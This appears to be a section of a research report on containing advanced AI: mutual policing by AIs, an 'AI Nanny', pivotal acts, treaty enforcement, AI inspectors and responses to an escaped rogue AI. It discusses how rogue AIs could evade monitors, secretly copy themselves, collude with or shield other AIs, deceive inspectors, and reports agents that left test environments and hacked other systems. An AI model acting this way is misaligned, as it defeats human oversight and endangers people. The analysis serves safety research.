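Goertzel and Pitt propose having AIs of roughly equal ability police one another, which avoids the problem of judging a more intelligent mind. If the AIs have similar ethics and one begins to go wrong, the others can correct it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar idea from the writer J. Storrs Hall, who expects many kinds of AI to exist, with the moral ones keeping the unsafe ones in check. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall argues that people have become better because they have become smarter, and that AIs will similarly develop a morality beyond the human one.

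A community of AIs can survive some bad members if the good ones notice them and are stronger. Sotala and Yampolskiy think a worldwide network of mildly superintelligent AIs might detect and stop a takeoff that people would miss. This is the main attraction of using AIs to restrain other AIs, and it doesn't depend on Hall's optimism about morality. But most of the AIs must have acceptable goals from the start, so the approach offers no protection against a flaw that most of them share.

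Goertzel and Pitt concede that a community is no protection against a member that goes through a hard takeoff while its ethics change. The others might still be able to respond in time, because together they control far more resources than any one member. In a community of 100 equally capable AIs, a rogue that kept doubling its capability would overtake the other 99 combined after seven doublings. It might need fewer, because the abilities of a group don't always add up. For example, 99 average chess players working together would probably still lose to a grandmaster.

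For comparison, Goertzel and Pitt point to BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Bitcoin, a digital currency, which both keep working as long as most of the network follows the rules. They think any one individual in a very large network would be extremely unlikely to take over enough of the computing power. Gaining computing power is one of the main ways an AI could take off, however, so their reasoning suits human cheats better than AIs. AIs are also easy to copy. If 100 members had an equal say, a rogue member that secretly added 100 copies of itself would have a majority.

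Goertzel and Pitt say mutual policing works best if each AI can inspect much of what the others are thinking. Their ideal example is Cyc, a system that stores knowledge as explicit logical statements, though they note that most researchers doubt this approach will ever produce advanced AI. For their own project, OpenCog, they planned a way for one AI to translate its thoughts into another's terms, but had not yet built it.

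AIs can inspect one another most easily when they think alike, but they are then also likely to miss the same problems, so ten identical copies may catch no more than one would. A community therefore needs AIs similar enough to understand one another but different enough to make different mistakes, and nobody knows whether such a balance exists for very capable AIs.

Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that there might be no natural distinction between a group of AIs and one AI spread over many computers. If the members of a group share enough of their thinking, there may be no separate AI to police the others.

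### A first AI that stops all others

Instead of relying on many AIs, developers could try to make the first powerful one prevent any rival from emerging. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes an AI that would look after humanity for a limited time, as a nanny looks after children. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

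- preventing the development of technologies that threaten its other goals
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- not changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence
- not doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

The argument for building such a system starts from the claim that nobody can stop technological progress. As technology advances, smaller and less skilled groups can do more damage, and people become less able to monitor them. Goertzel rejects a permanent ban on new technology as undesirable, and argues that the AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably be good for people. The Nanny could therefore give people time to work out how to build such a superintelligence.

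Goertzel has a good reason to think a Nanny would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence. The Nanny would hardly improve itself, so its designers wouldn't have to ensure that its goals survived repeated self-improvement. But it also has to arrive before any unsafe superintelligence, which may be even easier to build. Goertzel and Pitt admit that it is unclear whether a Nanny or an unsafe superintelligence is harder to build, and they imagine a team working on a Nanny while a more hurried team competes with it using the same code.

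Goertzel doesn't accept that the Nanny would become selfish once it had power. In his view, power corrupts people because of human psychology, and an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to replace them. He is more concerned that the Nanny will misunderstand its goals. He would therefore also require it to listen to thoughtful people who think it has done so, but concedes that it could misunderstand this requirement too.

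Omohundro argues that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no equals. If he is right, Omohundro's argument counts against Goertzel's own proposal with Pitt, because AIs in a community of equals would compete for resources.

The Nanny would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A world government or a superintelligent machine could be one. Its main advantage is that it can solve problems independent powers can't, such as ending a dangerous arms race. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might do little more than guarantee security and be almost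 unnoticeable in daily life.

A singleton run by an AI would enforce limits on other AIs, but nothing would contain the AI in charge. The outcome would then depend on that AI's goals, or on the people it obeyed.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the first developers to build a powerful AI will have to use it for a "pivotal act", a large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the first can, because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Building only weak, harmless AIs does nothing to stop them.

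Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems. He uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be, and doesn't advocate doing it. The example also shows why developers couldn't perfect the act by practising, since other people would notice the failed attempts. He would accept an AI that could perform such an act with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is so bad.

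In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe system if the world allows it. But he denies that the first successful developer should therefore shut down the others by force, which for him includes sabotage, threats and media campaigns against competitors. He argues that this plan is based on the false assumption that the developer has to act alone. Well before a company's AI is powerful enough to shut down competitors, it will probably have surprising abilities that the company can show to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

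Critch also thinks merely intending a pivotal act does harm. Competitors who learn of the plan have reason to race harder and to fear for their own safety. Other institutions won't want to work with the company planning the act, and its staff will start to distrust colleagues who have doubts. If the company gains the power it wants, it will feel pressure to use that power, perhaps rashly, before competitors can defend themselves. The company would also be trusting an AI that might be deceiving it. These are predictions about how people behave, and Critch offers no data for them, but they don't depend on whether the act would work.

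He does want humanity to be able to destroy the hardware of an out-of-control AI, preferably without explosives. He objects only to AI companies planning to do this themselves. The sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends a large change that many people and institutions carry out together. This requires more coordination but may involve less extreme risks.

*Pivotal acts means something specific* defends pivotal acts against more general criticisms, such as that no one has performed one before. It argues that advanced AI is so new that history is a poor guide. This is a fair answer to anyone who rules out pivotal acts on principle, but it doesn't address Critch's point about how the plan affects competitors before the act.

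This dispute depends more on how much time there is than on history. If five other developers are two years behind, outsiders may have time to act on a convincing demonstration. If the developers are only two months behind, a company that waits for new regulations will probably be too late, but it will also have little time to check whether its own AI is safe enough to use.

### How long an enforcer has

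An invented example shows how the time available depends on the rival's speed. Suppose an enforcer stays at a fixed level and is eight times as capable as a new rival. The rival needs three doublings to catch up. If it doubles its capability every two months, there are six months in which to detect and stop it. If it doubles every two weeks, there are six weeks. In general,

time available = doubling time × log₂(enforcer's lead)

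A 64-fold lead gives an enforcer only twice as much time as an eightfold lead, because the rival needs six doublings to catch up instead of three. The rival's doublings may also get shorter. If the first takes two months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the rival overcomes an eightfold lead in about 4.4 months.

Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly note that whether a takeoff is hard depends on who is trying to stop it. They warn that even a network of AIs 100 times as intelligent as a human-only network might meet an AI it couldn't stop. If intelligence grew as capability does in the example, an AI that started level with the human network and doubled its intelligence every two weeks would catch up with the AI network in just over 13 weeks.

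The enforcer's available time starts when the rival begins improving itself, even if no one has noticed. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, the crucial alert came 54 days after the first unintended internet access. Such a delay would take up less than a third of the six months but would be longer than the six weeks. An enforcer would probably notice problems faster than OpenAI did, but a rival that is trying to hide would probably also be harder to notice.

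When asked how the Nanny would recognise an invention more intelligent than itself, Goertzel compares the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees. This is a good reply as long as the inventors are ordinary people whom the Nanny can see. It is less convincing if they already have a capable AI's help or can hide the project for the first few doublings.

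Developers could let the enforcer improve too. If it doubled in capability every three months while the rival doubled every two, the rival would gain one doubling every six months and need 18 months to close a gap of three doublings. If the enforcer improved as fast as the rival, the rival would never catch up. But the enforcer would then be undergoing its own takeoff, and its designers would have to worry about whether it would keep its goals. Goertzel's Nanny avoids this problem by staying at nearly the same level for up to 200 years. However, its lead shrinks whenever people learn to build better AIs, so it may have to suppress research long before anyone starts a dangerous project.

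An enforcer that has little time will also make more mistakes. Suppose it watches 10,000 AI projects, one of which is dangerous, and classifies each project correctly 99 percent of the time. It will probably flag the dangerous project, but it will also flag about 100 harmless ones. It could investigate them all in six months, but if it had only a few days, it might have to shut down all 101, which would do a lot of damage even though the enforcer was working as intended.

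### The circularity objection

Sotala and Yampolskiy's main objection is that enforcement doesn't avoid the problem of giving AIs safe goals. Set out step by step, it is roughly this:

1. People can't reliably guard an AI much more intelligent than they are, so the guard has to be a capable AI.
2. Such a guard could ignore a rival, join it, or do serious harm itself.
3. People can therefore rely on the guard only if its goals are compatible with theirs.
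4. People want containment because they don't know how to give capable AIs such goals reliably.
5. Enforcement therefore needs a solution to the very problem that made it necessary.

They conclude that enforcement isn't really an independent approach, but a way of putting proposals for safe AI design into practice.

The third premise is stronger than Barrett and Baum's requirement, which is only that an enforcer be motivated to stop its rivals. Their requirement may not be enough, because AIs with that motive might do better to bargain than to fight. If two AIs each wanted all the world's resources, and each had an even chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of those resources, each could expect to gain 40 percent by fighting, but 50 percent by agreeing to split everything. People would get nothing either way. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly warn that AIs might unite against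 people instead of against the AIs that misbehave.

The objection is sound for powerful enforcers, but enforcement still reduces the number of AIs that have to be safe. Suppose 50 developers will each build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of making it safe. The chance that all 50 are safe is about 0.5 percent. If the first AI can stop the other 49, only the first has to be safe, and the chance of that is 90 percent. People would still have to work out how to give an AI safe goals, but only once, and they could choose the most careful developer to do it.

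This benefit depends on the safe AI coming first. If the order is random, the first AI still has a 90 percent chance of being safe. But if careless developers tend to finish sooner, that chance might be only 50 percent, and nobody could stop the first AI afterwards. A community doesn't offer the same benefit, since most of its members have to be safe.

### Enforcers with modest abilities

A possible reply to the circularity objection is that an enforcer doesn't need to be a powerful AI with wide-ranging goals. A program that reads another AI's output and blocks anything suspicious can be quite limited. If it can only block outputs, it could do little harm even with bad goals, apart from letting something dangerous through. An unnamed commenter on Critch's essay suggests as a general rule that a potentially dangerous AI should be no more powerful than its job requires.

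Yudkowsky rejects the most ambitious form of this reply, arguing that no AI weak enough to be safe could prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. The people it would have to stop don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as those trying to stop them. If a weak AI could stop them, people could probably do so already without it, and an AI that could do what people can't would be dangerous because of that ability.

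The argument is strong if a modest AI has to stop the whole world by itself, but weaker if it has help. A limited AI can read millions of computer logs a day, which people can't, so some useful tasks are beyond what people can do now but don't require a dangerous AI. A company could use such an AI to check its own models and then shut one down itself. To check other developers' models, the AI would need access to their computers. A developer with something to hide wouldn't grant access, so someone with authority would have to compel the developer to.

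A modest enforcer also becomes less reliable as the AI it watches becomes more capable. An enforcer that checks code for hidden flaws may catch nearly everything an AI of its own level could hide, but a much more capable AI might use a kind of flaw the enforcer has never encountered. Developers could replace the enforcer with a better one at each stage, but then the enforcers would gradually become powerful AIs themselves, and the circularity objection would apply again.

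In another version, which Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute to Holden Karnofsky, the first team to build an AI with no aims of its own, like a calculator, could use it to become powerful enough to stop others from building rivals. People would do the enforcing, so there would be no need to give an AI enforcer safe goals. The team would also become the most powerful group in the world.

### How AIs treat one another

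Experiments can partly answer whether an AI would act against another one. An AI that fails to report misconduct may have missed it, which would fail Barrett and Baum's condition of ability, or chosen to ignore it, which would fail their condition of motivation. To tell these apart, researchers could give a monitor the same records several times and change only what they tell it about the culprit. If it reported 90 percent of the misconduct when told that the culprit was an unrelated program but only 60 percent when told that it was a copy of itself, the difference would be due to leniency. If it reported less when told that the culprit would be deleted, it would be shielding the other AI.

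Results from 2026 give some evidence on both conditions. On ability, Anthropic's monitors and AI code reviewer caught some problems but missed others, even though, as far as the company could tell, nobody was trying to hide anything. These systems would probably do worse against a deceptive rival.

An AI enforcer could fail at its job without any loyalty to other AIs. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, agents sometimes harmed an absent team by doing each other favours. These agents were being helpful in the ordinary way and had no rival AI to conceal, but an enforcer with the same habit might do what a rival AI asked simply because it asked.

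Developers could also test enforcers while using them. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe checks that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for confined AIs. People could mix questions with known answers into the real ones, leave tempting resources where the AI isn't allowed to go, and give the same problem to several different kinds of AI to see whether their answers agree. To apply the first check to an enforcer, developers could plant cases of misconduct and see whether it identifies them. Comparing several AIs works less well, because they might all give the same false answer, even without communicating, if they had similar training and similar reasons to lie.

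### Who commands the enforcer

If developers built an enforcer that obeyed them perfectly, the circularity objection would be much weaker, but whoever gave the orders could decide who was allowed to build AI, and perhaps much else. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that general AI might give groups that control it overwhelming military, economic or political power. An enforcer would be especially dangerous in this respect, because the ability to find and stop hidden AI projects would also make it easy to find and stop political opponents.

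Goertzel and Pitt are strongly sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They point out that even a small group with good intentions can lose control of its technology. Someone may subvert its leaders, outsiders may seize the technology by force, or a member may defect for money or power. The Nanny seems hard to reconcile with this scepticism, and Goertzel and Pitt ask how it could come to power ethically.

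Goertzel thinks one group could install the Nanny without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments could install it by cooperating far more closely than they do now. He expects such cooperation to become easier as leaders come to understand the dangers of new technology. He admits that he dislikes bosses and bureaucracies, but he defends the Nanny as he defends government, as an unpleasant necessity.

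The comparison with government leaves out an important safeguard, the existence of many governments. Bostrom observes that if one state adopts ruinous policies, others may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and better societies elsewhere may inspire reform. None of this can happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom says "all the eggs are in one basket" with a singleton, though a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it.

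A singleton does not have to be a dictatorship either. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, and he argues that setting one up in advance could prevent a single state or elite from winning a technological race and taking everything. This is the best answer to the objection, but it requires people to agree on how to share power before anyone has the enforcer, because whoever commands it will then have little reason to share.

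Goertzel's rule against doing what a strong majority would oppose is a weaker safeguard. If a strong majority means two thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60 percent of people opposed. The Nanny would also have to estimate what people would think if they knew its plans, and nobody could easily check the estimate.

Designers also have to decide whether anyone may change the enforcer's goals. If someone can, that person effectively rules the world, and others will try to take their place. Several people could share the authority, as Guillotine's administrators do. That protects against one bad administrator but not against a large group of them who want power. Making the goals unchangeable prevents such misuse but also makes any mistake in them permanent.

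Bostrom warns that a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. The Nanny is supposed to avoid this by giving up power within 200 years. However, Goertzel's later article on the idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny designed to hold back superintelligence forever. Even with a time limit, the handover would depend entirely on the Nanny's own goals, because by then nobody else would be powerful enough to force it.

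## Governments as enforcers against rival projects

Containing one seed AI doesn't contain those built by other projects. A careful company can isolate its own models, but it can't inspect a competitor's data centre or order it to close. Governments can do both within their own borders, and powerful ones can put pressure on other states. Governments also already exist, unlike an AI able to suppress every rival project. Barrett and Baum count measures by the rest of society as containment but leave them out of their model. The closest measure the model includes is a review board, and they note that a board in one country may have no authority over research in another, a gap that a treaty could close.

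A government that wants to stop a rival project has to define what it forbids, detect projects that may be doing it, verify whether they are, and respond in time. Making one of these steps easier can make another harder. A ban on superintelligence is easy to state but hard to check. Governments could easily check for large data centres instead, but a ban on those may miss dangerous projects.

Sotala and Yampolskiy listed regulation among the most promising approaches for the medium term. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that borrows from those on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two proposals from 2025 are more detailed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute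 (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China.

| Step | Deterrence by sabotage | Verified halt |
|---|---|---|
| Define | No fully automated AI research | No large training runs and no research towards superintelligence |
| Detect | Espionage | Chip tracking, compulsory reporting, intelligence, whistleblowers |
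| Verify | Inspections, if rivals accept them | Inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers |
| Respond | Sabotage, from covert interference to military attack | Sanctions and export controls, then disruption of the project |

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Rivals couldn't trust it not to do this, and they would also be in danger if that state lost control of the AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was complete, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

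Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM disables a project in advance. The threat of MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible.

The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without people. A short lead matters much more during a recursion. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States. A six-month lead would make the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month.

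Advanced AI is currently easy to sabotage because it depends on huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to discuss red lines, agree on steps of escalation, leave their projects vulnerable and accept inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual sabotage may happen by default, and cites the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it.

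### Would the threat work?

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis tests the plan against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat must appear able and willing to carry it out. The threatened loss must exceed what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must weigh such losses when it decides what to do.

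Abecassis thinks the red line is the main weakness. A rival can approach it in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Anthropic, for example, had still not crossed the line in August 2026, even though AI already led about a quarter of its research. Abecassis also warns that recursive self-improvement might be over before anyone could react.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years under most projections, and that states could agree on earlier red lines. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But an attack on a power grid would be obvious, whereas a foreign government might not know that a recursion had begun.

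Another criticism is that sabotage may only delay a project, because developers can return to an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In crisis simulations that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China kept sabotaging each other, but both continued their AI projects. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American think tank, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

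An invented example shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a state. Suppose the state values dominance at 100 and would lose 20 if a rival wrecked its project. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, trying is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4 on average. Giving up is better only if sabotage works more than about 83 percent of the time, and that threshold is higher if the state fears that someone else will achieve dominance first.

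Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can help without stopping every project. A state that continues its project despite the threat has to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it also refuses inspections, it reveals its intentions. They hope the threat will work for some years, until states can move to a verifiable system. This is a reasonable case for using MAIM to gain time, but the threat is still weakest against the most determined state.

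The threat could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of sabotaging an American project. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better security could make covert sabotage impossible and leave missile strikes as the only credible threat.

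Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. A declared policy of attacking first could still make leaders more likely to act on ambiguous evidence, even though states would have reasons to attack without one. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Inspections would make the evidence less ambiguous, but the plan relies on threats to obtain them. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to see. The state could threaten something else its rival values until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be much broader and more dangerous coercion.

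Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each gathers intelligence, keeps up technically and makes its society more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no state suddenly becomes dominant. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over racing or restricting progress. Such plans might make war less likely, but they wouldn't stop anyone from building a seed AI. Concealing and dispersing AI infrastructure, as Mazarr advises, would also make a rival project harder to find.

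### A verified international halt

Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at the advanced chips and large computing sites that AI development needs. The MIRI agreement, which takes this approach, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could still use existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

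Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden group of chips could therefore break the rules on approval fairly easily, but a prohibited run would take years or need many more chips.

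The halt has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that if China paused too, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They expect most states to join a coalition led by the two countries. If a state refused and sanctions failed, members could disrupt its project by other means. The halt would therefore rest partly on the same kind of threat as MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a realistic route to such agreements.

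Scher and colleagues admit that no political will for the halt exists yet, but argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to create it. They suggest starting with transparency measures. But leaders could accept that the danger is real and still prefer another remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a related criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that inspired much of this debate. It finds that the book argues much more fully that the danger is real than that the remedy should be a treaty in particular, or that one should be enacted now. Root's game-theory study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), offers some encouragement, finding that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

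The monitoring could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous in this respect, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers and joint control by several states as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence that obeys its builders.

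Another weakness is that the chips would still exist, so a country that abandoned the agreement might train a dangerous AI before anyone could stop it. If the members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, despite the greater risk, because this lets people keep the benefits of existing AI.

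They reply to those who would rather pause later that a halt has to come before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be much more intrusive. Anthropic's figures for August suggest that this point is close, so a government that adopted the draft now would probably have to add such controls.

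### Progress that leaves few traces

Both proposals work best while dangerous AI needs large computing sites, which are fairly easy to find. Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much as computing power and are much harder to observe. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let its developers use less computing power.

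A government that watches only hardware can raise false alarms or miss real advances. In Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they fail to notice a powerful new design. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have far less information.

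Software progress also undermines the limit on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. A single discovery can also use up years of the safety margin. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress.

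For this reason, the agreement would ban research into more capable general AI. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

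That advantage shrinks as AIs take over the research. Suppose each person in a secret project independently has a 0.5 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of exposing it. The chance of exposure within a year is about 99 percent with 1,000 people, but less than 10 percent with 20 people and many AIs.

### AIs as treaty inspectors

Carl Shulman suggested in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) that AIs might help enforce arms control agreements. An AI inspector could read every log and line of code in a data centre, which no human team could do. It might also make inspections more acceptable because, as Arnold points out, spying to check on a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods. Two governments could put an AI inspector in a sealed computer inside the data centre, let it read everything, allow it to report only "violation" or "no violation", and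 then erase it, so that neither side would learn the other's secrets.

Both governments would first have to trust the AI inspector. Each would want to examine how the other had trained it, in case the inspector had learned to overlook certain violations, and no known test can rule that out. The inspector would see only the records its hosts gave it, so people would still have to find hidden computers. Models more capable than the inspector might be able to deceive it.

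Hendrycks and Khoja list AI-assisted inspections among the measures that states could adopt. Anthropic's use of Claude to measure its own automation is a simple version of such an inspection, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust the result, because the company chose both the records and the model. Arnold objects that the inspection tools don't exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

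### If an AI is already at large

If a seed AI escaped and copied itself to computers in many countries, governments would have to contain the AI itself. Vox notes that today's leading models already run in several data centres at once, and that shutting down a rogue AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme responses. He chose them because they might reach the whole world and because the United States could, in theory, carry them out alone at short notice.

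One option is to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions at high altitude. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings and modern components give some protection. The pulse could cripple the power and communications that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this option is highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

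Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. The internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and even a partial one would disrupt essential services. A shutdown also wouldn't remove the AI from computers it had already reached, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

The remaining option is to release other AIs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising and less destructive than the other options, but highly speculative. Firm human control might restrict a hunter AI too much for it to win, but without restrictions it might become a second rogue AI. One advantage is that its owners could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take computers by stealth.

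Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The study is preliminary and leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Such local measures could be enough if the AI needed a few large sites that cooperative governments controlled.

Officials would also have to work out who or what was behind an attack. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A government that mistakenly blamed another state might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

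### What governments had done by December 2026

None of the main measures that governments took or proposed in 2026 forbids anyone to build a seed AI. The measure that most immediately affects a rival's computing power is an American rule that came into force on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule as requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These companies had been using data centres abroad to get round limits on importing chips. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule may therefore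 slow a Chinese takeoff, but it does not limit American developers.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, applies to its signatories' own conduct. They promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The alerts could help with detection if the company responsible notices the incident and chooses to report it.

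In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could become a form of verification, but governments have not yet negotiated what the checks would cover or what would happen to a country that failed them.

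Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after their AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems. A company could avoid a market ban by keeping its most capable model for its own research. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) also reports that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a seed AI while its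 developer is still testing it, even though the AI could begin to improve itself then.

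## Whether containment can last through a takeoff

No government has yet banned companies from letting an AI improve itself, so developers may have to contain a seed AI while it becomes more capable. Barrett and Baum note that designers can confine the seed AI, its successors or the resulting superintelligence. Confinement that works on the seed AI may not work on the superintelligence. In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy described an apparent consensus that external constraints might give people more time with less advanced AIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones.

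The argument for that view has six premises. If all are true, containment will probably fail at some point during a takeoff, and people may not be able to recover.

### 1. Each generation is better at defeating barriers

A more capable AI can find more software flaws, argue more persuasively and plan further ahead, while the people guarding it stay much the same. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) proposes a container modelled on nuclear power plant safety systems, and supposes that IQ can measure machines. On that scale, an AI with an IQ of 100 that only answers questions could run a billion times without taking over the world, though it might cause accidents, whereas an AI with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once, whatever the question.

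But some barriers don't depend on outwitting the AI. A removed cable is useless to every generation of the AI, and the outer program that limits the water pump in the earlier example works however intelligent the AI is. Turchin adds that a confined AI has fewer ways to improve itself. It needs a method that it can invent without already being superintelligent and use without observers noticing. Building a model of itself, for instance, would more than double its use of computing power, which is easy to measure.

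The premise therefore holds mainly for barriers that rely on human judgement or on complicated software having no flaws, but most barriers around a useful AI are of this kind.

### 2. Barriers improve more slowly than the AI does

Turchin expects that building a complete containment system would take years, hundreds or even thousands of people, and billions of dollars. A new kind of AI might make the system obsolete as soon as it was finished. Babcock and colleagues also point out that software usually needs years of development and inspection before people trust it in safety-critical uses.

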